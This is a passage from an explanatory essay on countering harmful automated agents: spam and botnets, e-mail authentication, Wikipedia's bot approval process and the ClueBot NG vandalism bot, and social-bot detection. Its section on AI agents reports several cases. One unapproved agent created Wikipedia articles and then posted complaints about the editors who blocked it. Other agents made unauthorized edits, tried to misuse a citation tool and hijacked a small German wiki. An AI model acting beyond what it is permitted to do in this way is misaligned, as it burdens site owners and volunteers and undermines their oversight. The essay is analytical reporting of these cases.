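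Progress came after 2009, when the foreign press named Brazil the "King of Spam" and the task force began talking to executives as well as technicians. In 2010 the telecoms regulator joined an agreement under which operators would block the port once e-mail providers had moved 90% of their users. In 2011 the consumer protection department issued a note explaining that the change benefited consumers. Results were visible by early 2013, about eight years after the task force's first meeting.

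In 2009 Brazil topped an international list of addresses that had recently sent spam, with more than a million entries, or 17% of the total. CGI.br (2013) reported that by April 2013 it had fewer than 110,000, or 2%, and had dropped to 18th place. Souza and Monteiro ranked it 25th that October. The fall is too large to be an accident, but the percentages imply that the worldwide list had about 6 million addresses in 2009 and roughly 5.5 million in 2013. That estimate is crude because CGI.br rounded its figures, but spammers clearly still had plenty of machines in other countries.

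The Brazilian programme worked and was technically simple, but it did not emerge on its own. Most of the benefit went to people elsewhere, who received less spam, while the telecom companies faced the complaints. Spam wasted the companies' bandwidth, but they acted only after a national committee, a regulator and a ministry had each helped arrange the programme.

### Disconnecting McColo

Botnets also need servers from which their owners can send instructions. In 2008, McColo, a Californian hosting company, housed these servers for six major botnets. Complaints about its customers had achieved nothing. After The Washington Post showed its findings to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, both withdrew their service, and McColo went offline on 11 November (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*).

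After McColo was disconnected, spam fell by 70% at the filtering service run by Google (2009). Other estimates of the fall were as low as 5%, but there is good evidence that the disconnection caused it. Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists, records that McColo found another connection for a few hours on 15 November and its botnets began sending again.

By January, spam volume had risen 156% from its low point, which would put it at about 77% of its level before the shutdown. It recovered fully in the second half of March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), so the benefit lasted about four months. Disconnecting McColo did not repair the hijacked PCs, and *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that the number of known spam sources kept rising.

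Clayton's records cover a British provider with about 150,000 customers. Before McColo was disconnected, the provider could discard as many as 900,000 messages on some days simply because their recipients did not exist. Afterwards the figure was around 50,000. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of the spam that still arrived. McColo's botnets had apparently been sending much of the spam that was easiest to catch, so customers whose providers relied on these simple checks would have noticed less improvement than they would have expected from the headlines.

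Later disconnections achieved even less. MxToolbox's *Spam and Virus Trends from Google Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered within a month after the hosting company 3FN went down in 2009, and within two days after another, Real Host, did. These companies may have mattered less to spammers than McColo had. Spammers may also have arranged backup hosts after losing McColo, and Google had already suspected in March 2009 that they were building sturdier botnets to avoid a repeat.

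### Refusing the payments

Spammers find banks harder to replace than servers. In a study published in 2011, researchers bought goods from sites advertised in spam and traced the card payments. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of the spam that advertised products. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing these banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

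McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), most of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested in *Priceless* what happened when somebody did interfere with the payments. They explain that banks looked like a good target because a new bank account for a high-risk business takes weeks to arrange, and the old bank may keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it was holding against refunds. A seller can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars.

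The intervention did not require the banks' goodwill, because Visa and MasterCard threatened them with fines. A company whose goods were being counterfeited made a test purchase and complained to the card network, which identified the seller's bank. The card networks and brand owners had agreed on this procedure in negotiations that involved a White House official, so the intervention counts as a coordinated effort.

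McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks for two years, placing orders to see which accounts received the money. The table shows what happened to the next purchase from a network after one of its accounts went out of use, with and without a complaint.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
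|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from their banks, which would have cost them money, but they did not make pharmacies any more likely to stop selling. Sellers of counterfeit software fared much worse. One manufacturer complained about every network it could find and pursued each new account as it opened. By late November 2011, an affiliate wrote on a Russian forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for counterfeit software. Sixteen accounts is a small sample, but messages from inside the business support the conclusion that persistence made the difference.

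Sellers also adapted to payment intervention. Two software networks kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products while still counterfeiting those of other manufacturers. Pharmacies described their sales to the banks as cosmetics or groceries. Some began telephoning customers or asking for a scan of a driving licence to keep out investigators, but this also put off real buyers. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. McCoy (2016) reports that specialist firms were offering counterfeiters "bullet-proof" card processing by 2016. Payment intervention therefore raised sellers' costs for longer than disconnecting a host did, but only while somebody kept paying for the test purchases.

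### Checking who sent a message

None of these measures dealt with forged addresses. Work on that problem began with a June 2002 paper by Paul Vixie, which became the basis of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). A second standard, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), followed in 2007, and a group of large companies published a third, DMARC, in 2012. All three rely on records that the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes in the Domain Name System.

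Suppose a criminal sends a message that appears to come from alerts@bank.example. SMTP carries a second sender's address, which recipients rarely see, for returning undeliverable mail. The criminal sets this to an address at mailer.example, a domain he has bought. The receiving server then makes these checks:

1. For SPF, the server takes the hidden address and looks up which machines may send mail for mailer.example. The criminal wrote that list and included his own machine, so the message passes.
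2. For DKIM, the server finds a digital signature in the message that names mailer.example. It fetches that domain's public key and confirms that the signature matches the contents. The message passes again, because the criminal signed it with his own key.
3. For DMARC, the server reads the visible address and asks whether SPF or DKIM succeeded for that domain. Both succeeded for mailer.example and neither for bank.example, so the message fails.
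4. The server looks up what the bank wants done with failures. If the bank's policy is "reject", the server refuses the message. If it is "quarantine", the message goes to the spam folder. If it is "none", the bank asks only for a report, and the message may well reach the inbox.

The criminal could also put bank.example in the hidden address, but then the SPF check would fail because his machine is not on the bank's list. He cannot produce the bank's signature without the bank's private key.

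Adoption was slow, partly because the checks can reject legitimate mail. If a university forwards a graduate's mail to Gmail, the message arrives from a server that is not on the original sender's SPF list. A DKIM signature survives plain forwarding, but breaks if a mailing list adds a line to the message. Josephsen argued in 2006 that SPF was already defeated because spammers would always find somebody else's identity to borrow. Adoption was also slow because domain owners gained little from publishing records that few servers enforced, and mail providers could not refuse unauthenticated mail while so many legitimate companies were sending it.

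The largest providers ended the stalemate because they could impose terms on senders. Gmail first required some form of authentication, and unauthenticated messages to its users fell by 75%, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In October 2023, Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* announced stricter rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo imposed similar ones. From February 2024, some 22 years after Vixie's paper, these senders had to authenticate their mail, offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep complaints low.

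Enforcement tightened in stages. Microsoft began rejecting non-compliant bulk mail in May 2025, according to Red Sift, an e-mail security company. Gmail began rejecting such mail more often in November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

Google reported in October 2024 that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion that year, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays these figures, and both companies have an interest in them. If the percentage and the total cover the same period, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. The 265 billion is only about 5% of the unwanted mail that Gmail blocks in a year. Some of the reduction probably came from legitimate senders setting up their authentication records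 properly.

A sceptic could call authentication just another filter, since the receiving server still examines every message and decides whether to accept it. It also isn't a very good spam filter, because a criminal can pass all three checks by registering bank-alerts.example and setting up its records correctly, or by stealing the password to a real mailbox.

The objection is right about domains whose policy is "none", because a failed check there is only one more input to the filter. A "reject" policy is a redesign. Spammers can reword a message until it gets past a Bayesian filter, but without the bank's key or one of its machines they can't pass the check for bank.example, whatever they write and however many times they try. The policy protects only a domain's exact name, and only at providers that enforce it. It also helps the filters, since a domain that nobody else can use builds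 up its own record, and a provider can block a domain with a bad record without blocking the company it was imitating.

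## Permission: Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots and the policy that governs them

Unlike mail providers, which own their servers and can refuse any message, the volunteers who look after Wikipedia do not own the encyclopedia. Some of them still run bots that undo strangers' edits within seconds, and most editors tolerate this. Other editors recognise the bots' right to act because their operators went through a public approval process, which dates back to a well-meant bot that caused trouble.

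Anyone can edit almost any Wikipedia page and undo almost any edit, so a defender can technically do whatever a vandal can. Getting permission to run a defensive bot is harder, because the community bars unapproved bots however good their purpose. The case shows fairly well how counter-agents get permission. It shows less about how they fare against other software, because people did much of the vandalism by hand. The exceptions are programs that plant advertising links and, more recently, AI agents.

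### Rambot and the first rules

In October 2002 an editor called Ram-Man ran a program named Rambot, which turned US census tables into about 30,000 short articles on American towns in little more than a week. English Wikipedia had about 50,000 articles at the time, according to reframe[Tech]'s *My Colleague the Robot* (2017). An error in the data corrupted around 2,000 of the new articles, which made extra work for human editors. According to Wikipedia's history of its bots, Rambot also flooded the list of recent changes, so editors could no longer easily see what others were doing. Rambot counts as a harmful automated agent because of these effects, even though Ram-Man meant no harm and most of the articles were usable.

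Some editors then wanted to stop all bots, at least for a while. On an early Wikipedia discussion page, editors signed positions including "No bots", "Keep bots", "Avoid bots" and "Bots with restrictions", and one editor supported all four. Ram-Man favoured restrictions. A more radical proposal would have allowed only bots that ran on Wikipedia's own servers and used a restricted programming language. Under that redesign, the language could have made some kinds of damage impossible. The community chose a permit system instead. Anyone could write a bot and run it from home, but they needed approval before using it to edit the encyclopedia.

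### How a bot gets approval

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in 2024, a new bot goes through these stages:

1. The operator, who should be an editor in good standing, registers a separate account whose name shows that it belongs to a bot. The operator then files a public request that describes the task and links to discussions showing that other editors want it done.
2. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers with programming experience, question the operator, and anyone else may comment. The group usually allows a short trial, in which the operator checks the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes.
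3. The group approves or declines the task. An approved bot gets a flag that relaxes some technical limits and hides its edits from the default list of recent changes.
4. The operator remains responsible for any damage. Many bots have a stop button, administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or strays from its task, and editors can ask for a re-examination that may end in the loss of approval.

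An administrator can block an unapproved bot on sight unless it is only doing a small amount of testing on practice pages or editing only its operator's own pages.

The policy also limits errors. Bots may not normally make changes that call for judgement, such as correcting spelling, because nobody can foresee every case in which the correction would be wrong. Undoing vandalism calls for at least as much judgement, but the policy gives it as an example of a permissible exception, provided that the community has accepted a false-positive rate. The exception makes sense because removing vandalism, such as an insult in a biography, is more urgent than correcting a misspelling.

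R. Stuart Geiger, an ethnographer, followed one bot through the approval process in a chapter of *Critical Point of View* (2011). HagermanBot signed comments that their authors had left unsigned. Its programmer, Hagerman, applied on 1 December 2006. A member of the approvals group requested a demonstration and asked one technical question, then approved the bot about a day later. No other editor took part. On 3 December the bot started work and signed 790 comments.

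Editors had long added missing signatures by hand without much objection, but some people soon complained about a program that did it instantly and every time. When one asked who had given Hagerman the right, he pointed to the approval. This did not satisfy the objectors, who began to argue about whether software should alter a person's comment at all. Hagerman settled the argument by adding an opt-out list that anybody could join. The administrator who suggested the list wanted bots to be "better behaved than people". Other bot programmers later added similar features.

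The approvals group had given Hagerman formal permission, but many editors accepted the bot only once they could opt out of it. An anti-vandalism bot can hardly let vandals opt out, so it has to win acceptance by making few mistakes and being easy to stop.

The approvals group also makes mistakes. The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reported in *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) that a trial allowing anyone with suitable experience to join the group ended in February 2008, after a self-nominated member hurriedly approved a bot that broke the policy. Candidates then began to seek approval from the wider community. Even so, the process takes a defender little time. Hagerman needed three days from registering the bot's account to putting it into service. Vandals need no approval, but three days is a small disadvantage for a program that may run for years.

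### From word lists to a neural network

Vandalism was getting worse before the first of these bots appeared. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) estimated how often readers saw damaged pages, using later edits to identify the damage they removed and estimates of how many people had viewed each version. Of roughly 51 billion views, about 188 million, or 0.37%, were of a damaged page. Editors repaired 42% of the damage almost immediately, before anyone else was likely to have seen it. But the chance of seeing a damaged page grew exponentially from 2003 until about the middle of 2006, when the growth seemed to stop, and the paper suggested that new repair bots were the reason.

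AntiVandalBot, one of those bots, checked every edit as it arrived and reverted (undid) blatant vandalism and spam. Its operator, an administrator called Tawker, was also the Bot Approvals Group member who approved HagermanBot. In November 2006 Tawker entered AntiVandalBot as a candidate for the Arbitration Committee, the volunteers who settle Wikipedia's worst disputes. When another editor removed the candidate statement, the bot reverted the removal. It was a joke, but it annoyed some editors and showed how easily an operator could use a trusted bot for a purpose that nobody had approved.

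ClueBot, which followed in 2007, also relied on lists of suspicious words and hand-written rules, much as early spam filters did. Bots of this kind caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism, according to *User:ClueBot NG*, the Wikipedia page where the makers of a later bot describe their work. The makers had some reason to understate how well earlier bots worked. But if the figure is even roughly right, the early bots are unlikely to have ended the growth in damaged views on their own. Semi-protection, which restricts who may edit certain pages, began in December 2005 and may have helped.

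ClueBot NG, launched in 2010, gave up the word lists. Christopher Breneman wrote the part that detects vandalism and Cobi Carter the part that connects it to Wikipedia. The bot handles each edit as follows:

1. It applies the Bayesian method that Graham used for spam to the added words, and separately to the added two-word phrases, after learning from edits that people have already labelled as vandalism or constructive.
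2. It feeds these results and many other statistics about the edit into an artificial neural network, a program that learns complicated patterns from examples. The network gives the edit a score between 0 and 1.
3. It compares the score with a threshold. To set that threshold, the operators choose the highest share of good edits that they are willing to revert by mistake. The software then finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit, using human-reviewed edits that it did not learn from.
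4. If the score is above the threshold, some simple rules can still spare the edit. The bot does not revert trusted users, or people with many edits and few warnings. It normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day.

The last rule helps honest newcomers, who can make the edit again, but it helps persistent vandals just as much. Unless the page is on a list of exceptions, a vandal's second attempt stays until a person removes it.

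With the limit on false positives set at 0.25%, ClueBot NG caught about 55% of vandalism. The operators later lowered the limit to 0.1%, and the share caught fell to about 40%. Suppose that 7,000 of every 100,000 edits are vandalism. The two settings then give these results:

| | Limit of 0.25% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism reverted | 3,850 | 2,800 |
| Vandalism left for people | 3,150 | 4,200 |
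| Good edits reverted by mistake | about 233 | 93 |
| Share of the bot's reverts that are mistakes | 5.7% | 3.2% |

The stricter limit spares about 140 good edits and leaves people another 1,050 acts of vandalism to clean up. On these figures, the operators treated one wrongly reverted edit as at least as bad as seven or eight acts of vandalism that a person would have to undo. There should be fewer mistakes than the table shows, because the rules in the last step remove some.

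The share of reverts that are mistakes depends heavily on how common vandalism is. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 edits were vandalism, the stricter setting would revert 400 of them along with 99 good edits, so about one revert in five would be a mistake. With 7% vandalism, a program that approved every edit would be right 93% of the time, so the makers' report that the bot classifies more than 90% of edits correctly at its most accurate setting is less impressive than it sounds.

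Not every community accepts even the stricter limit. German Wikipedia does not let programs like ClueBot NG revert people's edits on their own, reframe[Tech] reports. Its editors use Huggle, a tool that flags suspicious edits for a person to judge. The software could presumably do the same job in both places, so the difference is in what each community permits. One worry behind this caution is that automatic reverts drive away newcomers.

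### What the bots miss, and four outages

In June 2009, when the first ClueBot was running and ClueBot NG did not yet exist, an editor called Aetheling tried to measure how long vandalism lasted with both people and bots looking for it. In a study hosted by The Signpost, Aetheling searched back through the histories of 100 random articles for the latest clear case of vandalism in each and recorded how long it had survived. Of the 25 cases found, eleven lasted two minutes or less, and the reported median was four minutes.

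That median covers only the 23 cases that somebody had already corrected. Including the two that were still on the page when Aetheling found them raises the median to five minutes, which is still impressive. The average is useless because one case, which lasted about 106 days, accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total time in the sample. Aetheling estimated that about 10% of vandalism survives for months or years, but in a sample of 25 that estimate rests on two or three cases.

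Readers of the study found a more serious problem than its size. Aetheling sampled articles rather than edits, so a page that vandals attack daily counted no more than one they had attacked once. Editors probably watch frequently attacked pages more closely, so the true median may be shorter. The search also stopped at the latest case in each article, so it could miss an older, subtler one that was still there. The study could therefore have underestimated both the share of vandalism that is gone in seconds and the share that lasts for years.

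The vandalism most likely to survive was also hard for a program to detect. Some people changed the spelling of an obscure name or swapped one plausible place for another. A bot with a strict limit on false positives has to leave such edits alone because they look much like good corrections.

The bots' breakdowns provided a better test of what they contribute. In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated the outages as natural experiments and found that bad edits took almost twice as long to be reverted without the bot. A smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted at first, but those that were missed were eventually reverted too. Geiger concluded that people had taken over the bot's work but did it far more slowly.

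This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison over several years, because little else about Wikipedia would have changed each time the bot stopped or restarted. It suggests that ClueBot NG mainly made reverts faster, which matters most on busy pages. If a page gets 600 views an hour, one or two people will see an insult that the bot reverts in ten seconds, while about 80 will see one that a person takes eight minutes to revert.

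The outages also show the weakness of depending on volunteers, who generally develop and run such bots in their own time (Geiger, 2015, *The Bot Multiple*). Nobody had promised Wikipedia that ClueBot NG would keep running, and although it reviewed every edit to one of the world's most popular websites, it could be down for weeks. Wikipedia coped because thousands of people could do the same job by hand. Usenet's volunteer cancellers went on strike to point out a similar dependence, and the sites they protected had less to fall back on. The four outages were fairly short, so they do not show whether Wikipedia's editors would keep up the extra work for a year.

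ClueBot NG has since become a little less fragile. Volunteers provided server resources for the project, but by 2024 it was running on a hosting service that the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, offers to volunteer programmers. The Foundation therefore partly sponsors the bot's upkeep, although nobody prompted its invention. The source code is public, so a successor could take over in principle, but the bot is hard to get running, according to Wikipedia's page on it.

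### Link spam and changes to the site

Advertising links are the part of the problem most like e-mail spam. A program can add the same link to many pages, and its operator may make money. In 2011, University of Pennsylvania researchers found that spammers mostly tried to make their links last, which failed because Wikipedia's editors were too diligent. The researchers then devised a more aggressive attack that exploits the delay before people respond. It could succeed even if the link were removed within an hour, as long as enough readers clicked on it first.

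They also built a defence that recognises characteristic signs of link spam, and added it to STiki, a tool that scores new edits as they arrive. STiki originally ignored the text of an edit and looked at features such as the time of day, the length of the editor's comment and the past record of the user and the article. It shows the most suspicious edits to volunteers, who decide whether to revert them. This avoids the permission problem because a person makes every revert, but it brings back some of the delay that the attack exploits. The team's research methods were controversial enough to prompt a separate paper on the ethics of spamming for science.

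Wikipedia had already reduced the incentive to post spam links. Search engines rank a page higher when respected sites link to it, so a link on Wikipedia could raise an advertiser's ranking for as long as it stayed up. In January 2007 English Wikipedia began adding a "nofollow" tag to its outgoing links, which search engines treat as an instruction not to count them. This is a full redesign because it removes the ranking benefit from every spam link, including those nobody finds. The tag doesn't stop readers from clicking spam links, however, and the attack that the Pennsylvania team devised four years later depended on clicks.

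Semi-protection, by contrast, lets an administrator restrict editing of a page to people whose accounts have existed for a few days and made a few edits. Vandals then have to prepare an account in advance, and most of those who are just fooling around will not bother. But semi-protection also blocks every newcomer with something useful to add, whereas ClueBot NG would have wrongly reverted one in a thousand of them. Administrators therefore reserve it for pages under heavy attack and usually lift it later.

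The edit filter, which English Wikipedia switched on in March 2009, is harder to classify. Experienced editors write rules for it, and the site's software checks each edit against them before saving it. Depending on the rule, the software can label or refuse the edit, or warn the person making it. The filter is a counter-agent rather than a redesign, even though it is built into the site, because it still has to recognise each bad edit and a vandal can reword an edit to get past it. Its better access lets it stop an edit before it appears, which a volunteer's bot cannot do.

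All of these changes needed more authority than an anti-vandalism bot does. A programmer can propose a bot and run it from a spare computer, but only the people who control the software can alter the site's links or check edits before they are saved. Wikipedia's volunteers can discuss such changes and ask the Foundation to make them.

### AI-written articles and agents that edit

Language models produce a kind of damage that ClueBot NG is poorly suited to catch. The bot learned from edits that volunteers had labelled as vandalism, and a fluent article containing false statements probably looks more like a constructive edit than like an insult. People have mostly had to spot such text themselves. In the first half of 2025, staff at Wiki Education, a group that supports new contributors, found more and more text with signs of machine authorship, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd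 places. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the style was not a big problem because other editors could fix it, but the organisation worried about whether the text was true.

English Wikipedia responded by changing its rules in steps. In August 2025, editors were allowed to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. Wikipedia then added a guideline against generating new articles with language models. On 20 March 2026, volunteers adopted a policy that bans using them to write or rewrite article content. One reason was that editors were "being overwhelmed" by reports about AI, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

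Agreement had taken a long time. Contributors wanted a change but rejected earlier proposals as too vague or too rigid, an administrator explained in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). The version that passed lets editors use a model to suggest copyedits to their own writing and to translate articles from other languages. Translations are subject to further guidelines because machine translation has reportedly introduced errors before, as Information Age notes.

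The new policy sets no specific penalty, though repeated misuse can lead to a suspension or a permanent ban, and it is unclear how Wikipedia would enforce the rule (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Even without a reliable detector, prohibiting AI-written articles means that an editor who finds one no longer has to check every sentence before arguing for its removal. But somebody still has to notice the article, and a person who uses a model carefully without disclosing it may well go undetected.

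Wikipedia had less trouble deciding what to do about an AI agent that edited under its own name. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began researching and writing articles by itself. Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of Covexent, ran the account. Editors blocked it for creating articles without approval, according to International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). The principle that a bot needs permission dates from Rambot, so the editors did not have to judge the quality of the articles or wait for the new policy on AI text.

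The agent then published blog posts complaining about the editors. Jacobs told a reporter that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so he may have prompted the posts. Gizmodo reports that he called the block an overreaction and objected to the editors' attempts to stop the agent with a killswitch and identify its operator. Anyone who applies for approval in the normal way has to identify themselves as the operator, and many provide a stop button.

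In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said that such agents could alert editors to niche news that people would otherwise miss, but that he would not let them edit directly because they were not trustworthy enough. German Wikipedia takes a similar approach to anti-vandalism software, in which the program points something out and a person decides what to do.

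The permit system works less well on an operator who never applies for a permit and does not identify the agent. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents that it believed OpenAI had operated. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the Foundation said that almost all the edits were tests and that none appeared on pages that general readers would see. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that some were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking service that the Foundation hosts. They sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

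The Foundation found no sign that the agents had stolen information, and their edits did little harm. But it started looking for them only after reports that agents had tried to break into other organisations' services, and it published its findings almost five months after the outage. The Foundation was worried by how much effort the investigation took, and many smaller sites would not have had the resources for one. Its volunteers and security staff had to find the agents' activity and clean it up, and it asked AI companies to build agents that website owners can easily identify and control. Wikipedia already requires this of anyone who runs a bot, but it can enforce the requirement only by blocking accounts, which does little to deter someone who can open another.

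A wiki with fewer active users fared much worse. German software developers used to share notes on DseWiki, a site about 25 years old, but it had gone largely quiet by the time AI agents found it and began using it for their own purposes, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*. Because the site was communal, visitors could presumably remove what the agents wrote, as on Wikipedia, but few people were still around to do it.

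## Recognition: telling bots from people on social media

A spam filter classifies messages, and ClueBot NG classifies edits. On social media, the text of a post is often harmless, and the damage comes from misleading readers about who controls the account. For example, a marketing firm can make a politician seem popular by praising them from a thousand accounts that appear to belong to different people. A defender has to work out whether a person runs an account, and has to keep up as the bots change.

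A social bot is an account run at least partly by software that posts and interacts with other users. Some are useful, such as those that pass on news of disasters. Others pose as people to inflate somebody's follower count, push up the price of a share or spread political messages, as Yang, Varol and colleagues describe in *Social Bots* (2023). Many accounts are only partly automated, and researchers have never agreed on how much automation makes an account a bot. Most of the research concerns Twitter (now X), which gave researchers free access to its data until 2023.

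### From single accounts to groups

Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, dates the first work on detecting automated accounts to January 2010 and sorts the bots into three waves. Until about 2011, bots had few followers and showed obvious signs of automation. Second-wave bots had fuller profiles and no longer repeated one message, but they often followed one another, which exposed the whole network. Third-wave bots, which Cresci dates from 2016, have many real followers, post mostly ordinary material, and look more like people's accounts than like earlier bots.

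The early detectors judged one account at a time. Most learned from labelled examples, as Graham's filter and ClueBot NG did, but each example was a whole account, and the features included follower counts and the timing of posts as well as their text.

Fake followers cost as little as $12 per thousand, and Cresci's group needed only 19 features to recognise them. Botometer, the best-known detector, uses more than 1,000 features. It feeds them to a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the data. In the early versions, an account's score was the share of trees that classified it as a bot.

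A detector of this kind can recognise only bots that resemble the examples it was trained on. Chao Yang and colleagues built one for the second wave of bots, and it worked well until the third wave arrived.

From about 2012, several teams began comparing accounts with one another. A single bot may pass for a person, but bots with the same operator share a task and tend to carry it out in similar ways. One method, called digital DNA, looks for these similarities without needing labelled examples. It writes each account's history as a string of letters, for example A for a post, C for a reply and T for a repost. The histories AATCATTTCA, CATTTCAAAC and TCCATTTCAT all contain the sequence CATTTCA. People's accounts share short sequences by chance, but when a group shares a suspiciously long one, the program labels its members as bots.

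Other group detectors map who reposts whom and look for unusually dense clusters, or sort accounts by the timing of their activity. Another compares the joining dates and follower counts of a group of accounts with those of an ordinary group. It can show that somebody has inflated the group, but not which accounts they added. All these methods have trouble with small groups, which provide little evidence, and with devoted human supporters who act together and so look automated.

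Cresci classified 236 detectors published since 2010. In 2018, new detectors that look for groups of accounts outnumbered new ones that judge accounts singly for the first time. Facebook and Twitter publicly acknowledged the importance of coordinated behaviour that year, about five years after researchers had turned to it. But the companies keep their detectors secret and may have started looking for coordination earlier.

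Plenty of work went into detecting bots, but much of it was sponsored. European Union research programmes helped fund the experiment described next, and DARPA held a bot-detection contest in spring 2015.

### What Twitter and its users caught

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, tested how well Twitter, ordinary users and existing detectors recognised the newer bots. They had discovered one group during the 2014 mayoral election in Rome, when a marketing firm working for a candidate used almost 1,000 automated accounts to repost whatever he wrote. Dozens of people tried to start conversations with these accounts. A second group advertised a phone app, and a third advertised products on Amazon.

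The team left all the accounts alone for years and then checked which ones Twitter had suspended.

| Type of account | Number | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Older: fake followers | 3,351 | 73.5% |
| Older: posted scam links | 100 | 99.0% |
| Older: spammers from an earlier study | 1,000 | 8.6% |
| Newer: promoted the Rome candidate | 994 | 4.6% |
| Newer: promoted the phone app | 3,457 | 3.8% |
| Newer: promoted Amazon products | 467 | 0% |

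Cresci's later review summarises these results as 60% of older bots removed and 5% of newer ones. The 60% is an average over very different groups, and fake followers make up three-quarters of the accounts. Without them, Twitter had suspended only 17% of the older bots. "Older" and "newer" also refer to how crude or careful the bots' design was, not to the age of their accounts. The accounts that posted scam links, which count as older, dated from 2014 on average, while those that promoted Amazon products, which count as newer, dated from 2011. These figures also count only suspensions, and Twitter may have recognised some bots without acting.

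To test human judgement, the team recruited 247 Twitter users from 42 countries who were comfortable with technology. At least three of them looked at each account, and its label was decided by majority vote. They correctly labelled 1,385 of 1,516 older bots (91%) and 1,267 of 1,377 genuine accounts (92%), but only 328 of 1,393 newer bots (24%).

The team admitted only people who could pass a test on easy accounts, including older bots, so the 91% probably overstates how well an average user would do. The 24% is also worse than it looks, because these people had shown that they could spot a bot. However, they earned two cents per account, so they had little reason to look for long.

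The team then ran several detectors on two of the newer groups, each mixed with genuine accounts. BotOrNot was Botometer's name at the time.

| Detector | Share of Rome bots caught | Share of Amazon bots caught |
|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot | 21% | 95% |
| Chao Yang's classifier | 17% | 41% |
| Digital DNA | 97% | 86% |

BotOrNot's result on the Amazon group shows that a detector of single accounts could still catch some newer bots. Its failure on the Rome group shows that a good result on one group is weak evidence of how a detector will do on another. Digital DNA did best overall, but it had an advantage. The same researchers had developed it and had also identified the newer bots by hand, by looking for accounts that behaved alike, which is much the same thing that Digital DNA measures. Bots that behaved differently from the rest might therefore have been left out of the test.

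### Why detection lags behind

Cresci calls bot detection reactive. Researchers or platforms start designing a better tool only after they notice a group of misbehaving accounts that existing tools miss. Until the new tool is ready, the bots' operators are largely free to carry on. Each new kind of bot therefore starts a new recognition lag and invention lag.

Spam filters coped with the same problem by retraining on each day's mail. This worked because users recognise spam, so every message they mark gives the filter a correct example to learn from. But if people recognise only a quarter of the newer bots, a detector trained on their labels will repeat their mistakes.

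Cresci hoped researchers could get ahead by generating kinds of bots that did not exist yet and training detectors on them. When Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues simulated possible future bots in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019), the best detector's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.30. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of bots a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The team used the results to propose an improvement, but described the experiment as limited in scope.

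In 2020 Cresci could cite one case in which artificial bots had improved a detector's training, and he judged the approach "still in its infancy". *Adversarial Botometer* (Najari, Rafiei and colleagues, 2024) still described testing detectors against generated, human-like bots as under-researched. The approach can expose weaknesses in a detector, but nobody can check in advance whether the artificial bots resemble the ones that operators will build. There is no good evidence that it has prepared a detector for a new wave of bots before it arrived.

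### When most accounts belong to people

The base rate matters as much here as it does for ClueBot NG. Suppose 1% of a platform's one million accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the people.

- There are 10,000 bots, and the detector flags 9,000 of them.
- There are 990,000 people, and it flags 49,500 of them.

Only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged accounts are bots. Using the number of flagged accounts to estimate the total number of bots would give a figure almost six times too high.

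In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of bots caught and *f* the share of people wrongly flagged, the share of alarms that are correct is

*bt* ÷ [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The table applies this to the same detector at three base rates.

| Bots among all accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
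| 15% | 135,000 | 42,500 | 76% |

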